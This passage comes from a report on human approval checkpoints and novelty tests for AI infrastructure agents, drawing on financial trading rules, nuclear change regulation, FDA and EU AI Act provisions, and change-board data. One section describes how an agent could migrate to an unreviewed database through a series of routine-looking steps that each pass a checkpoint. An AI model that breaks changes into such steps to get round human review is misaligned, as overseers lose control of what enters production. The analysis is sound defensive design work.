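Other articles cover new and altered algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems to make sure it doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the trading venue. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment or substantial update. Before deployment, the firm sets limits on the number of securities, orders and venues and on the size of positions. The European Commission explains that these limits should be cautious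 even if the algorithm has already worked well at another venue.

The kill function in Article 12 lets a firm cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. It can't reverse completed trades, such as the 4 million at Knight.

| Provision | Nearest control | Who sets the number or decides |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 15: maximum messages | Change-rate limit | The firm |
| RTS 6, Article 15: throttle on repeated executions | Change limit, then a synchronisation checkpoint if staff investigate before re-enabling | The firm sets the number, and a designated person re-enables |
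| RTS 6, Article 5: authorisation of a new or substantially updated algorithm | Approval gate | A person designated by senior management |
| RTS 6, Article 8: limits set before deployment | Change limits, as in a progressive rollout | The firm |
| RTS 6, Article 11: review of material changes to live systems | Approval gate, provided the reviewer can refuse | A person designated by senior management |
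| RTS 6, Article 12: kill function | Emergency stop | The firm |
| Rule 15c3-5: capital limits and checks for erroneous orders | Limits on total exposure, and on orders over a short period | The broker |
| Rule 15c3-5: annual review | Periodic review, but trading doesn't stop for it | The broker, with the chief executive's certification |

Firms therefore choose most of the numbers themselves. RTS 6 fixes a few. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and firms must run an annual stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. For market and credit risk limits, it lists what a firm must take into account, including its capital, trading strategy and experience. This is sensible, because a cap that suits a small fund would be too low for a large broker to operate under. But it also leaves the choice to firms that may lose business if the cap is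 tight.

RTS 6 is stricter when a firm gives clients electronic access to a market under its own trading code. Only that firm may set or change the clients' limits. If a firm wants to send an order its own controls have blocked, it may do so only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorise it.

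The details above follow the copy of RTS 6 that the United Kingdom kept in its own law, which may come to differ from the EU version. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* lists its latest update as October 2025, and the UK's official legislation website lists changes not yet applied to its copy of the European Commission text. In the United States, the SEC proposed in June 2026 to repeal Rule 611, a separate trading rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the proposal includes "conforming amendments" to the Market Access Rule and other provisions that refer to Rule 611.

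### Knight's 45 minutes with a throttle

The figures below are illustrative and assume that Knight's trades came at a steady rate and that the loss grew in proportion to them. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second. At that rate, a throttle set to disable SMARS after 100,000 repeated executions would have done so after about 68 seconds.

| Hypothetical rule | Trades at most | Loss |
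|---|---|---|
| No limit, as happened | 4,000,000 | $460 million |
| Cap of 500 trades a second, with no stop | 1,350,000 | $155 million |
| SMARS stops after 100,000 trades and stays off | 100,000 | $11.5 million |
| Same throttle, but staff re-enable it five times without finding the fault | 600,000 | $69 million |
| A separate 100,000-trade throttle on each of eight servers, all running Power Peg after the rollback | 800,000 | $92 million |
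| Each parent order stops after 1,000 trades | 212,000 | $24 million |

The cap on trades per second only slows the losses, so how much it helps depends on how quickly people react, as with the damage bound for Google's load balancers. The throttle works even if nobody notices the fault, but staff must then leave the system off. That might have been hard at Knight, where staff spent 45 minutes without working out what was wrong and customers' orders would have been waiting.

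Stopping all of SMARS would also have halted seven healthy servers. A limit on each parent order would have left them running, but Knight would have lost about $13 million more. The right threshold depends on how many trades a genuine order needs. If large orders often take more than 1,000 trades, staff will either have to re-enable them repeatedly or raise the threshold.

None of these rules would have prevented the deployment mistake or the losses made before the system stopped. Knight would still have had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back those it had sold short, and other investors would still have traded at distorted prices. The proportional estimate probably overstates the cost of the early trades. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so its later trades probably cost more than its first ones.

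Enforcing the $2 million account limit would have stopped the trading even sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have reached its limit in less than a second. But the account also held positions from other sources, and a limit that tight might have stopped trading on ordinary days too.

### Citigroup's two failures

Citigroup's London trading arm had such controls, and two failures there show how they can go wrong. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describes an incident in May 2021 that closely resembles Knight's. A client sent an order for one stock, and Citigroup's router began to produce about 600 child orders a second. It had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it.

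Citigroup had a control to block duplicate orders. That January, its technology team had switched off a separate, redundant check, and a software bug disabled the duplicate-order control as well. Citigroup's own monitors showed nothing, because a disabled control sends no alerts. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. An IT team then asked the trading desk for approval to cancel the parent order, and finished cancelling it by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, about 650,000 of the orders went out in those 18 minutes. Requiring approval for an emergency stop makes little sense, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a delayed one.

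The second failure began on 2 May 2022, when a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the quantity by a price. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

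A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets. Another pop-up showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Stage | Value of orders |
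|---|---|
| Basket created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic suspensions and limits that the trader couldn't override together held back about 93% of the basket's value, while the warnings he or she could override held back none of it. Rate limits appear to account for much of what was stopped during trading, since the PRA counted 234 alerts for message-rate suspensions.

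The trading algorithm was working properly. It divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which happened to act as another rate limit. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute, so the trader had time to see an unexpected position, find the mistake and cancel the order about 14 minutes after selling began. By then, the main index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

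The New York desk had capped the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 this hard limit was $4 billion. London had no such limit, though one would have stopped the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. In March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the Covid pandemic, staff loosened the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. An expiry date like the one on Google's overrides would have restored the old threshold unless someone justified keeping the new one.

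The people who should have caught the error were also overstretched or missing information. The staff who normally watched these trades were on leave, and one post on their desk had been vacant for a year. The staff covering for them were busy with clients' questions about the falling market and didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team didn't send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

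A warning that a trader can dismiss is a weak approval gate, because the person who made the mistake is also the approver. It is weaker still if it appears every day. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had dismissed a similar pop-up and explained that it came up frequently because of data problems. That August, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody on certain European trading desks was monitoring such overrides.

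### Whether the rules have worked

Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. In May 2024 the PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, after discounts for settling. The PRA's lawyer, writing for 11KBW (2024), described the PRA's fine as that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The penalties show that regulators will punish weak controls, but all three trading failures happened at firms the rules already covered.

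Knight had carried out the required reviews, but its compliance staff mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that he didn't notice. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

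FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, presents periodic testing of controls as the basis for the annual certification. Sending a deliberately duplicated order through the whole system could reveal a missing control, which an inventory can't do. Citigroup tested its algorithms one system at a time, without following an order from one system to the next.

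In August 2020, the PRA wrote to the firms it regulates about a lack of industry progress on trading controls. Citigroup assessed itself against the letter, found weaknesses in all 11 areas, and listed 59 remedies. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its traders also made about 985 unapproved changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients. Only 31 of these raised the limit, and the traders hadn't known that they needed approval.

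Enforcement cases can't show how well the rules work overall, because regulators investigate failures. If a throttle stops a faulty algorithm within seconds, there is usually no fine and no public account. A fair test would compare the rate of runaway incidents, including near misses, per million orders before and after each rule. The Citigroup figures are better evidence about particular controls, because they show how much of one bad order each stage stopped. But they come from a single morning, and firms differ in their systems and limits.

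### Orders and infrastructure changes

Some of these rules apply directly to infrastructure. Knight's failure was a faulty deployment to a group of servers, and Articles 5 and 11 cover the release of software into production. An agent that updates eight servers could perform the double-check that Knight lacked by comparing the version on every server before the new function receives any work.

The limits on trading are harder to transfer to infrastructure. Every share order has a quantity and usually a price or a market value, so a firm can add up thousands of orders in dollars. Limiting the number of orders isn't enough, so RTS 6 also requires limits on the value and volume of each order. Citigroup's mistake began as one instruction to sell one basket, which would pass any limit on the number of instructions.

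Infrastructure changes have no common unit like the dollar. Restarting one server may affect nobody, while deleting one database may close a business. An operator can approximate the size of a change by counting machines or users, but a machine count understates changes to shared services. Deletions probably need their own limit, because a deleted database may be impossible to recover, whereas a firm can offset an unwanted trade by making the opposite one, at some cost.

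Trading losses also tend to show up faster than infrastructure faults. Knight's positions were visible within minutes of the opening, even on a poor monitoring screen, and RTS 6 requires firms to check their records against those of the venues. A throttle that allows a minute of trading can therefore prevent most of the loss. Google's load-balancer script could have run for days before any measurement showed an error, so an infrastructure throttle may have to count changes over days as well as minutes.

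Stopping also has different consequences. When a broker switches off an algorithm, its customers can often trade through another firm, but an infrastructure agent that stops halfway through a repair may leave the service down or half its servers on a different version. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. The equivalent for an infrastructure agent would be to finish or reverse the step in progress before waiting for someone to re-enable it.

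## Rules that decide which changes are new enough to need review

European trading law requires someone to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update before it goes live, so firms must first decide which updates are substantial. Reviewing new infrastructure components requires the same kind of decision. Dangerous changes skip review if the rule is too loose, and reviewers spend their time on routine changes if it is too strict. The US nuclear industry has argued for decades over which changes need review, and its rule is unusually detailed.

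### The nuclear rule

The operator of a US nuclear plant may make some changes on its own authority, but others require a licence amendment, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve beforehand. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes need an amendment. It requires the operator to compare each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and analyses the accidents and malfunctions that the plant must withstand.

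The current text of *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR defines a change as an addition, removal or modification that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Design functions include those that the safety analyses rely on and those whose failure would start an accident.

The plant's engineers first check whether a more specific regulation governs the change and whether it would alter the technical specifications in the licence. Altering those specifications always requires a licence amendment. The engineers then screen the change for adverse effects on design functions. If they find none, the plant can go ahead. Otherwise they evaluate the change against eight criteria, and the plant must apply for an amendment if the change meets any of them. The right-hand column below gives rough equivalents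 for a fleet of servers.

| The plant needs prior approval if the change would | Equivalent for servers |
|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | A familiar outage would happen more often |
| Make a known malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | The standby database would fail more often |
| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | The familiar outage would affect more users |
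| Make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse | A failed server would take longer to replace |
| Create the possibility of a different type of accident | Two services that used to fail separately could fail together |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | A failed write would corrupt data instead of returning an error |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The agent could take more servers offline than the fixed maximum |
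| Depart from an evaluation method used in the safety analyses | A new health measurement would replace the one used to judge updates |

Four of the criteria allow a minimal increase in a danger that the report already covers. The two about new accidents and new malfunction results allow none, because the report has no baseline for measuring an increase.

When a plant decides that a change doesn't need NRC approval, it must write down why. It keeps records of changes to the facility until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it also sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. If the plant wrongly decides that a change doesn't need approval, the formal report may reach the NRC nearly two years after the change.

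An earlier version of the rule, quoted by the NRC (1998), was stricter. It required approval if the probability of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", or if a malfunction "of a different type" became possible. Read literally, this covered many harmless changes. NRC staff (1999) proposed a revision that allowed minimal increases and replaced a malfunction's "type" with its "result". A pump that stops because of a software bug affects the plant in the same way as one that stops because of a broken wire, so a new cause no longer requires approval if its result has already been analysed.

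### New controls for the feedwater pumps

*Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the nuclear industry's trade association, repeatedly uses an example of replacing analogue controls with digital ones. A plant has two main feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators, each with its own analogue control system. The owner wants to replace both control systems with digital ones from the same supplier, running identical software.

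The two control systems would stay separate, but a single bug could now disable both, which engineers call a software common cause failure. The analogue systems did not have this weakness, so the change counts as adverse in the screening and goes on to full evaluation.

A change that involves software can still pass the screening. NEI also describes digital transmitters that replace analogue ones in the system that starts a plant's emergency equipment. Each has a simple internal design and fails only in ways that the old ones could. Engineers have tested them comprehensively, and similar transmitters have run reliably elsewhere for a long time. The plant can install them without a full evaluation, even though this system is far more important to safety than the feedwater controls.

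For the feedwater controls, engineers must next judge how likely the shared failure is. They consider the design, the quality of the process that produced it, and operating experience with the same hardware and software. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, such as thorough testing for a short operating history. The likelihood is "sufficiently low" if the failure is much less likely than the single failures in the safety report and about as likely as shared failures the report leaves out, such as maintenance errors.

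If the engineers judge it sufficiently low, the new controls pass the criteria on accident frequency, malfunction likelihood and new types of accident. If not, the engineers have to ask whether benefits of the digital system, such as better overall reliability, offset the added risk. NEI presents the same replacement with each outcome, and both times refers to an imaginary "design change package X" for the reasons. The examples show what follows from the judgement but give little help in making it, and two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the level is sufficiently low.

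Suppose the owner goes further and puts both feedwater controls and the controls for the turbine's steam valves into a single digital device. The safety report already analyses four accidents: too little feedwater, too much feedwater, the steam valves all closing, and the steam valves all opening. A failure of the shared device could cause either feedwater accident at the same time as either valve accident, and nobody has analysed those four combinations. If the engineers can't show that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, the owner needs NRC approval.

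NEI counts an accident as a different type if engineers need a new analysis to cover it, rather than a revision of an existing one. This test can also work for computer systems, with recovery plans in place of accident analyses.

The guidance also covers the controls that people use. Replacing a valve's control knob with up and down arrows on a touchscreen passes the screening if operators can adjust the valve as well as before. A new display that makes the plant's condition harder to judge, or slows the operators' response, has an adverse effect even if no pump or valve changes. An infrastructure agent that rearranges an alarm dashboard could do similar harm even if it changes no servers.

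### The dispute over shared software failures

Regulators and industry took almost two decades to settle how the rule applies to software. The NRC endorsed an industry guideline in 2002, with qualifications, but according to NEI, plants did not apply it consistently or thoroughly. *NRC Issues Draft Revision to Its Endorsement of Industry Guidance* (Morgan Lewis, 2016) reports that a 2015 review led the NRC to seek clearer wording on several of the eight criteria, including the one on new types of accident. In 2018 the NRC clarified how engineers could use a qualitative assessment, the judgement that decides the feedwater example.

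NEI wrote new guidance that year, and the NRC at first planned to endorse it only with exceptions. They disagreed mainly about malfunctions with a different result. NEI's text implied that a result could be different only if a safety analysis had already evaluated the malfunction. Under that reading, the plant wouldn't need approval if no analysis existed, because the new result would have nothing to differ from.

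In its reply to a public comment, the NRC agreed that NEI's reading was wrong because the absence of an earlier analysis did not satisfy the rule. That reading would have let a plant treat a gap in its knowledge as evidence that a change was routine, and those gaps are likely to be largest for the newest equipment. An agent could make the same mistake by searching a service's incident history, finding nothing about a certain kind of failure, and concluding that the failure can't occur.

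NEI sent the NRC a revised text in May 2020. NRC staff told an advisory committee that the changes had removed the need for their exception, and the final NRC guide endorsed the revision with some additions. Plants may still use a qualitative assessment to judge for themselves whether a shared software failure is sufficiently unlikely. NEI's guidance rules out that assessment when plants replace the reactor protection system, the system that starts emergency equipment, or the internal logic of either.

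Nuclear plant engineers classified similar changes differently, even though they were trained, had a written rule and answered to a regulator. The NRC revised the rule in 1999 partly because plants applied the old criteria inconsistently, and the new criteria led to similar complaints. An operator of computer systems should expect at least as much inconsistency from a one-line policy that "major" changes need review.

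### Risk numbers and the 2026 proposal

*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would let plants replace some of this judgement with calculation. A plant could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radiation. If a change increased those frequencies by a small enough amount, the plant could conclude that it doesn't make accidents or malfunctions more than minimally more likely. The model would have to cover the change fully, the NRC would have to have accepted it for an earlier application, and the plant would have to maintain its safety margins and layers of protection.

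The proposal keeps the criteria on new accidents and new malfunction results. That makes sense because a risk model can calculate probabilities only for failures that someone has put into it, so a change could score well and still create a failure the model omits.

A second amendment concerns the methods plants use to evaluate safety. At present, a plant usually needs approval to adopt a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. NRC staff explained in 1997 that comparing a plant before and after a change is valid only if engineers use the same method for both analyses. Otherwise, a better result may come from the new method rather than a safer plant. The same problem arises if an agent installs a new version of a program and a new error counter together.

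The NRC argues that this restriction discourages plants from adopting more accurate computer models. It would instead approve a plant's programme for testing its models and measuring their uncertainty, and the plant could then change methods within that programme. It says one generic programme would not be enough, because the physics and sources of error vary so much between reactors and methods.

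The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman expects the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October the NRC finalised a different rule, which ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls the first major reactor rule completed under the same presidential order, so the changes to 50.59 were evidently still pending.

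### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model as new data arrive can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, because a new FDA review each time would be slow. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application.

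FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and the cumulative effect of all of them.

Suppose a device detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, provided the new version detects at least as many strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. If a retrained model fails either condition, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer would need a new application to make the device detect tumours as well, because that changes its intended use.

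A plan like this moves human review earlier, to when people decide what may vary and which measurements will count as success. It suits changes that recur in a predictable form. However, it is only as reliable as the test set, and the FDA doesn't see each new version's results before that version reaches patients.

The EU AI Act also exempts planned changes. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented beforehand are not substantial modifications.

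The Act's human oversight duties, in Article 14, will apply to AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

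Many infrastructure agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that restarts web servers doesn't easily fit this description. Where Article 14 does apply, it requires that people can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It doesn't require them to approve each change, so a company could comply without any checkpoint for new components.

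### New services and new packages

Google's production readiness review is a closer model for software. Before reliability engineers take responsibility for a service, they examine how it behaves in production. They might check whether an update affects too much of the service at once, or whether errors go to the central logs. The development team fixes any problems, and the reliability engineers learn to run the service before taking it over.

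Google's Cruz and Bhambhani report in *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* that each review occupied two or three engineers and typically lasted two or three quarters. Google responded by building common frameworks that include monitoring, traffic control and other standard parts, which leave reviewers less to examine in each service built from them. The review is thorough, but it is triggered by the handover of a whole service, so a new dependency inside a service that has already passed can escape it.

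Other companies use the age of a package (a reusable piece of software) as a simple test of whether it is safe to install. Attackers sometimes take over a trusted package and publish a malicious version, which automated tools may then install within minutes. A "cooldown" makes those tools ignore any version younger than a set age. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025), the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten such attacks. In eight, the attackers had less than a week before someone discovered the malicious version. He concluded that a seven-day wait would have stopped most of the attacks, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one.

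Ten attacks chosen by one writer are a small sample that can't include undiscovered attacks. The result is still persuasive for the common case, where someone steals an account and quickly tries to steal passwords, because the delay has so little downside.

Critics object that if everyone observes a week-long cooldown, nobody installs a malicious version during that week and notices the damage. Woodruff expects security companies to find most attacks, since they scan new packages as they appear and gain customers by reporting attacks first. That works for malicious code that a scanner can recognise. But an engineer discovered the one attack that would have outlasted a 14-day wait, a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils, after he installed the new version and investigated why logins on his machine had become slow. A cooldown also delays urgent security patches unless the company exempts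 them.

A package's age is a poor test of whether it is new to a company. A ten-year-old database package passes every cooldown, even if nobody at the company has ever used it.

### A novelty test for an infrastructure agent

These rules all compare a change with some earlier record of what people have examined. For an infrastructure agent, the record would list the components in production with their permitted versions, the actions the agent may take on each, what each depends on, how it can fail and how the team would recover. A change then needs a synchronisation checkpoint if the answer to any of these questions is "yes" or "unknown":

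1. Does it introduce a component, dependency, permission or type of action that isn't in the record?
2. Could it cause a failure for which the team would need a new recovery plan, as opposed to a revision of an existing one?
3. Could it make an existing recovery method stop working, for example by deleting data or converting it to a format that the old version can't read?
4. Does it alter the agent, its tools, its limits or the measurements that people use to judge its changes?
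5. Would any of these answers be "yes" for all the changes since the last review taken together?

An "unknown" counts as a "yes" for the reason the NRC gave in its dispute with NEI. Ordinary software can answer most of the questions about components, permissions and tools by comparing lists, and this software should run outside the agent's control. The questions about failure and recovery need judgement, so an agent may propose an answer, but a person should make the final decision.

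| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a web application | Usually routine | The agent has restarted it before, and the team knows how to recover if it doesn't come back |
| Upgrade a program from version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2 | Routine if the record allows this range of versions and the upgrade adds no dependency | The old version still works with the same data |
| Move to a new database engine | Checkpoint | New component, new kinds of failure and a new recovery plan |
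| Give the agent a tool for editing internet address records | Checkpoint | New type of action, and a change to the agent itself |

A restart can need review too. Restarting a program that keeps unsaved orders in memory loses those orders, and a team that has only restarted programs without such data has no plan for recovering them. The novelty test won't catch a loop of restarts, but the rate limit is meant to.

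Version upgrades are the hardest of the four to classify, because every upgrade contains some code that has never run in the system. If all new code counted as novel, people would have to review nearly everything. A version range in the record works like the FDA's plans. People review the range once, along with the tests each version must pass and perhaps a seven-day cooldown. The range shouldn't cover an upgrade that rewrites stored data, even if the supplier calls it minor, because rolling it back may fail.

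A person needs to review the new database engine before it holds any data that users depend on. The team can then add the engine to the record, along with the actions the team has reviewed. Creating a test database might become routine, while deleting one still requires a person's approval.

The tool for editing address records is new to the agent, even if it is decades old and every engineer in the company knows it. It also affects changes that people have already classified as routine. An agent that misdiagnosed a slow website could previously restart it, but with the new tool it could also send the site's visitors to the wrong server. The team therefore has to review both whether the tool works and what the agent might do with it in familiar situations.

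### How small steps can defeat the test

Without the last question on the list, an agent could move a company to a new database engine and never reach a checkpoint. Suppose the test compares each change only with the system as it stood the day before:

1. The agent upgrades a shared library within its permitted range. The new version happens to include support for the new engine.
2. It starts another copy of an approved general-purpose server image, and a routine configuration script installs the engine there.
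3. It adds the new server to the list of destinations for the nightly data export.
4. It directs 1% of read requests to the new server, then 5%, then 20%, and finally all of them.
5. It switches off the old database, which by now receives no requests, as unused equipment.

Each step resembles something the agent has done before. The agent may take small steps without trying to avoid review, since they are good engineering practice and progressive rollout depends on them. The sequence therefore looks like careful work until someone examines the steps' combined effect.

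The nuclear rule partly has the same problem. It treats changes already made under 50.59 as part of the plant's safety report, even before the plant issues the next update. Engineers therefore evaluate a new change against the plant as it is, which helps them notice how two modifications interact. But each small increase in risk also becomes part of the baseline for the next change. The rule sets no number for the "minimal" increase it allows. If the limit were 5%, 20 successive changes could each pass and together multiply the frequency of an accident by 1.05^20, or about 2.7.

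The FDA's general guidance on changed medical devices advises manufacturers to decide whether a device needs a new clearance by comparing it with the version the FDA last cleared and considering the cumulative effect of all changes since. The EU AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" likewise refers back to the initial conformity assessment, so an unplanned change doesn't count as planned just because the provider makes it gradually.

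An infrastructure agent needs both comparisons. Comparing against the current state shows whether the next step is safe now, and comparing against the last state that people reviewed shows how far the system has moved since then. In the database example, the second comparison reveals an unreviewed engine as soon as the script installs it, before the export sends it any data. Only a completed human review may update the record of the reviewed state. If the agent's own successful changes could update it, the new engine would count as a known component without anyone having reviewed it.

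The comparison also has to cover every agent and script that can change the same system, since five agents could each do one of the five steps. It will still miss components that no inventory lists, such as a program hidden inside an approved image. A checkpoint after a fixed number of changes gives people a chance to find these components, because it doesn't depend on classifying the changes correctly.

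## Approval boards, release freezes and risk scores

Companies had to choose which changes people should review long before they had AI agents. Many assigned the review to a change advisory board, a group that meets, often weekly, to approve, postpone or refuse proposed changes to production. Its members usually come from operations, security, the teams that build the software and the parts of the business that depend on it. They read a change ticket, a form that describes the change and normally gives its purpose, timing, test results and rollback plan, but they rarely read the code.

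Boards usually sort changes into classes. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as restarting a web server. The board approves this type of change in advance, much as the FDA approves retraining plans, so staff can repeat it without asking. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* (2021) defines a normal change as one that must go through the complete process. An emergency change, such as installing a security patch, takes a faster route because it can't wait. Many firms also have a class of major changes, which carry high risk or could have a large impact and usually need approval from both management and the board.

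### GitLab's procedure

GitLab's *Change Management* is the current procedure for making changes to GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and build software. Individual staff members approve each change, so nobody has to wait for a board to meet.

| Class | Example | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Any change that takes the site down | A senior engineer or manager from another team, and the engineer on call |
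| C2 | A change to how web traffic reaches the servers | The same, but without a fixed notice period |
| C3 | Removing old servers from the configuration | One colleague |
| C4 | Running a familiar operation that alters live data | Nobody |

At GitLab, engineers must give at least two weeks' notice of a C1 change they can plan. If the change will take the site down, they should tell customers five to six weeks ahead and remind them four times in the last two weeks. GitLab's tools block ordinary deployments by default while a C1 or C2 change is in progress, which limits how many changes run at once.

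Engineers at GitLab open a change request if the change carries some risk, involves manual steps, affects several departments or requires a pause in other deployments. To judge the risk, they ask whether anyone has attempted the change before and how thoroughly they have tested it. A "maybe" counts as a yes. Ordinary application releases are exempt, and the company wants as many changes as possible to avoid traditional paperwork.

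The C4 class covers changes that are very low-risk and common, "or which are fully automated". That makes sense for a fixed script that engineers have run many times, but it would be a problem for an AI agent. Read literally, it could exempt an agent's first attempt at something, because no person takes part in it.

### What boards approved at 23 financial firms

For its review, the FCA collected figures on more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Its main sample was eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers. Their change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

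The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this rubber-stamping. It also suspects that respondents who told the FCA they were confident about approving major changes overrated themselves. The failure figures seem to support that suspicion. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, even though major changes usually get the most scrutiny.

But major changes are riskier to begin with, and a high approval rate may mean that engineers repair or drop weak proposals before the meeting. The figures also don't show how the rejected changes would have turned out. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, and 34 of the 900 it approves cause incidents, in line with the 3.8%. With that 90% approval rate, the board prevented about four incidents if it chose its rejections at random, but 100 if every rejected change would have caused one.

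A board that never rejects anything can still help by asking for better tests or scheduling two risky changes for different evenings. The FCA suggests that many boards perform this "flight control" role. Such coordination would have helped at Twitter, where operators took machines out of service without knowing what their colleagues were doing. However, software can check for clashes faster than a weekly meeting.

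Emergency changes had a slightly lower failure rate than other changes, at 1.5%, despite going through fewer checks. The FCA's plausible explanation is that staff may already have an incident open for the original problem and not record a new one. Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, so a fast route can easily come into regular use.

Firms that released smaller changes more often did better on the FCA's measure of success, which combines the number of incidents per change with their severity, duration and whether customers noticed. Most firms updated their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Among firms that updated them at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment, and 89% used microservices, small programs that teams can release separately. These firms also tended to have less old technology, and firms with a lot of old technology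 had more failures and emergency changes. With data from 23 firms, it is hard to say whether frequent releases made changes safer or whether modern systems let firms release often and fail less.

Counting incidents per change is also misleading because the rate depends on how a firm groups its modifications into releases. If a firm releases ten modifications together and one is faulty, its failure rate is 100%. If it releases them separately, the rate is 10%, although customers encounter the same fault. The FCA's use of severity and duration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

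In the review, changes accounted for 24% of the incidents that the sampled firms rated as high severity and 17% of the serious incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, although changes are commonly said to cause most outages. Both shares are far below the 58% in Google's cluster networks. However, the review gives the number of incidents resulting from changes as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. Most firms also didn't track changes made by their suppliers, and an approval board can't review changes it doesn't know about.

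### The DORA surveys

*Accelerate* (2019), a survey-based report by the software delivery research programme DORA, found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, but did find support for DORA's hypothesis that added approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases.

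DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change during development, backed by automated checks. For example, a check might reject any change that raises computing costs above a set amount. Approval boards would coordinate teams and improve the process instead of approving individual changes. Survey respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be top performers, so some of the harm attributed to approval may come from not knowing whom to ask.

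The 2.6 figure partly reflects release speed, because DORA's measure of performance includes how often and how quickly teams release, and a board that takes a week to approve a change makes both worse by design. The finding about failures matters more for safety, but it is a correlation between survey answers. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after trouble with releases, as Amazon later did after a series of outages. DORA concludes that more approvals will make things worse, but this habit could produce the correlation even if approvals did no harm.

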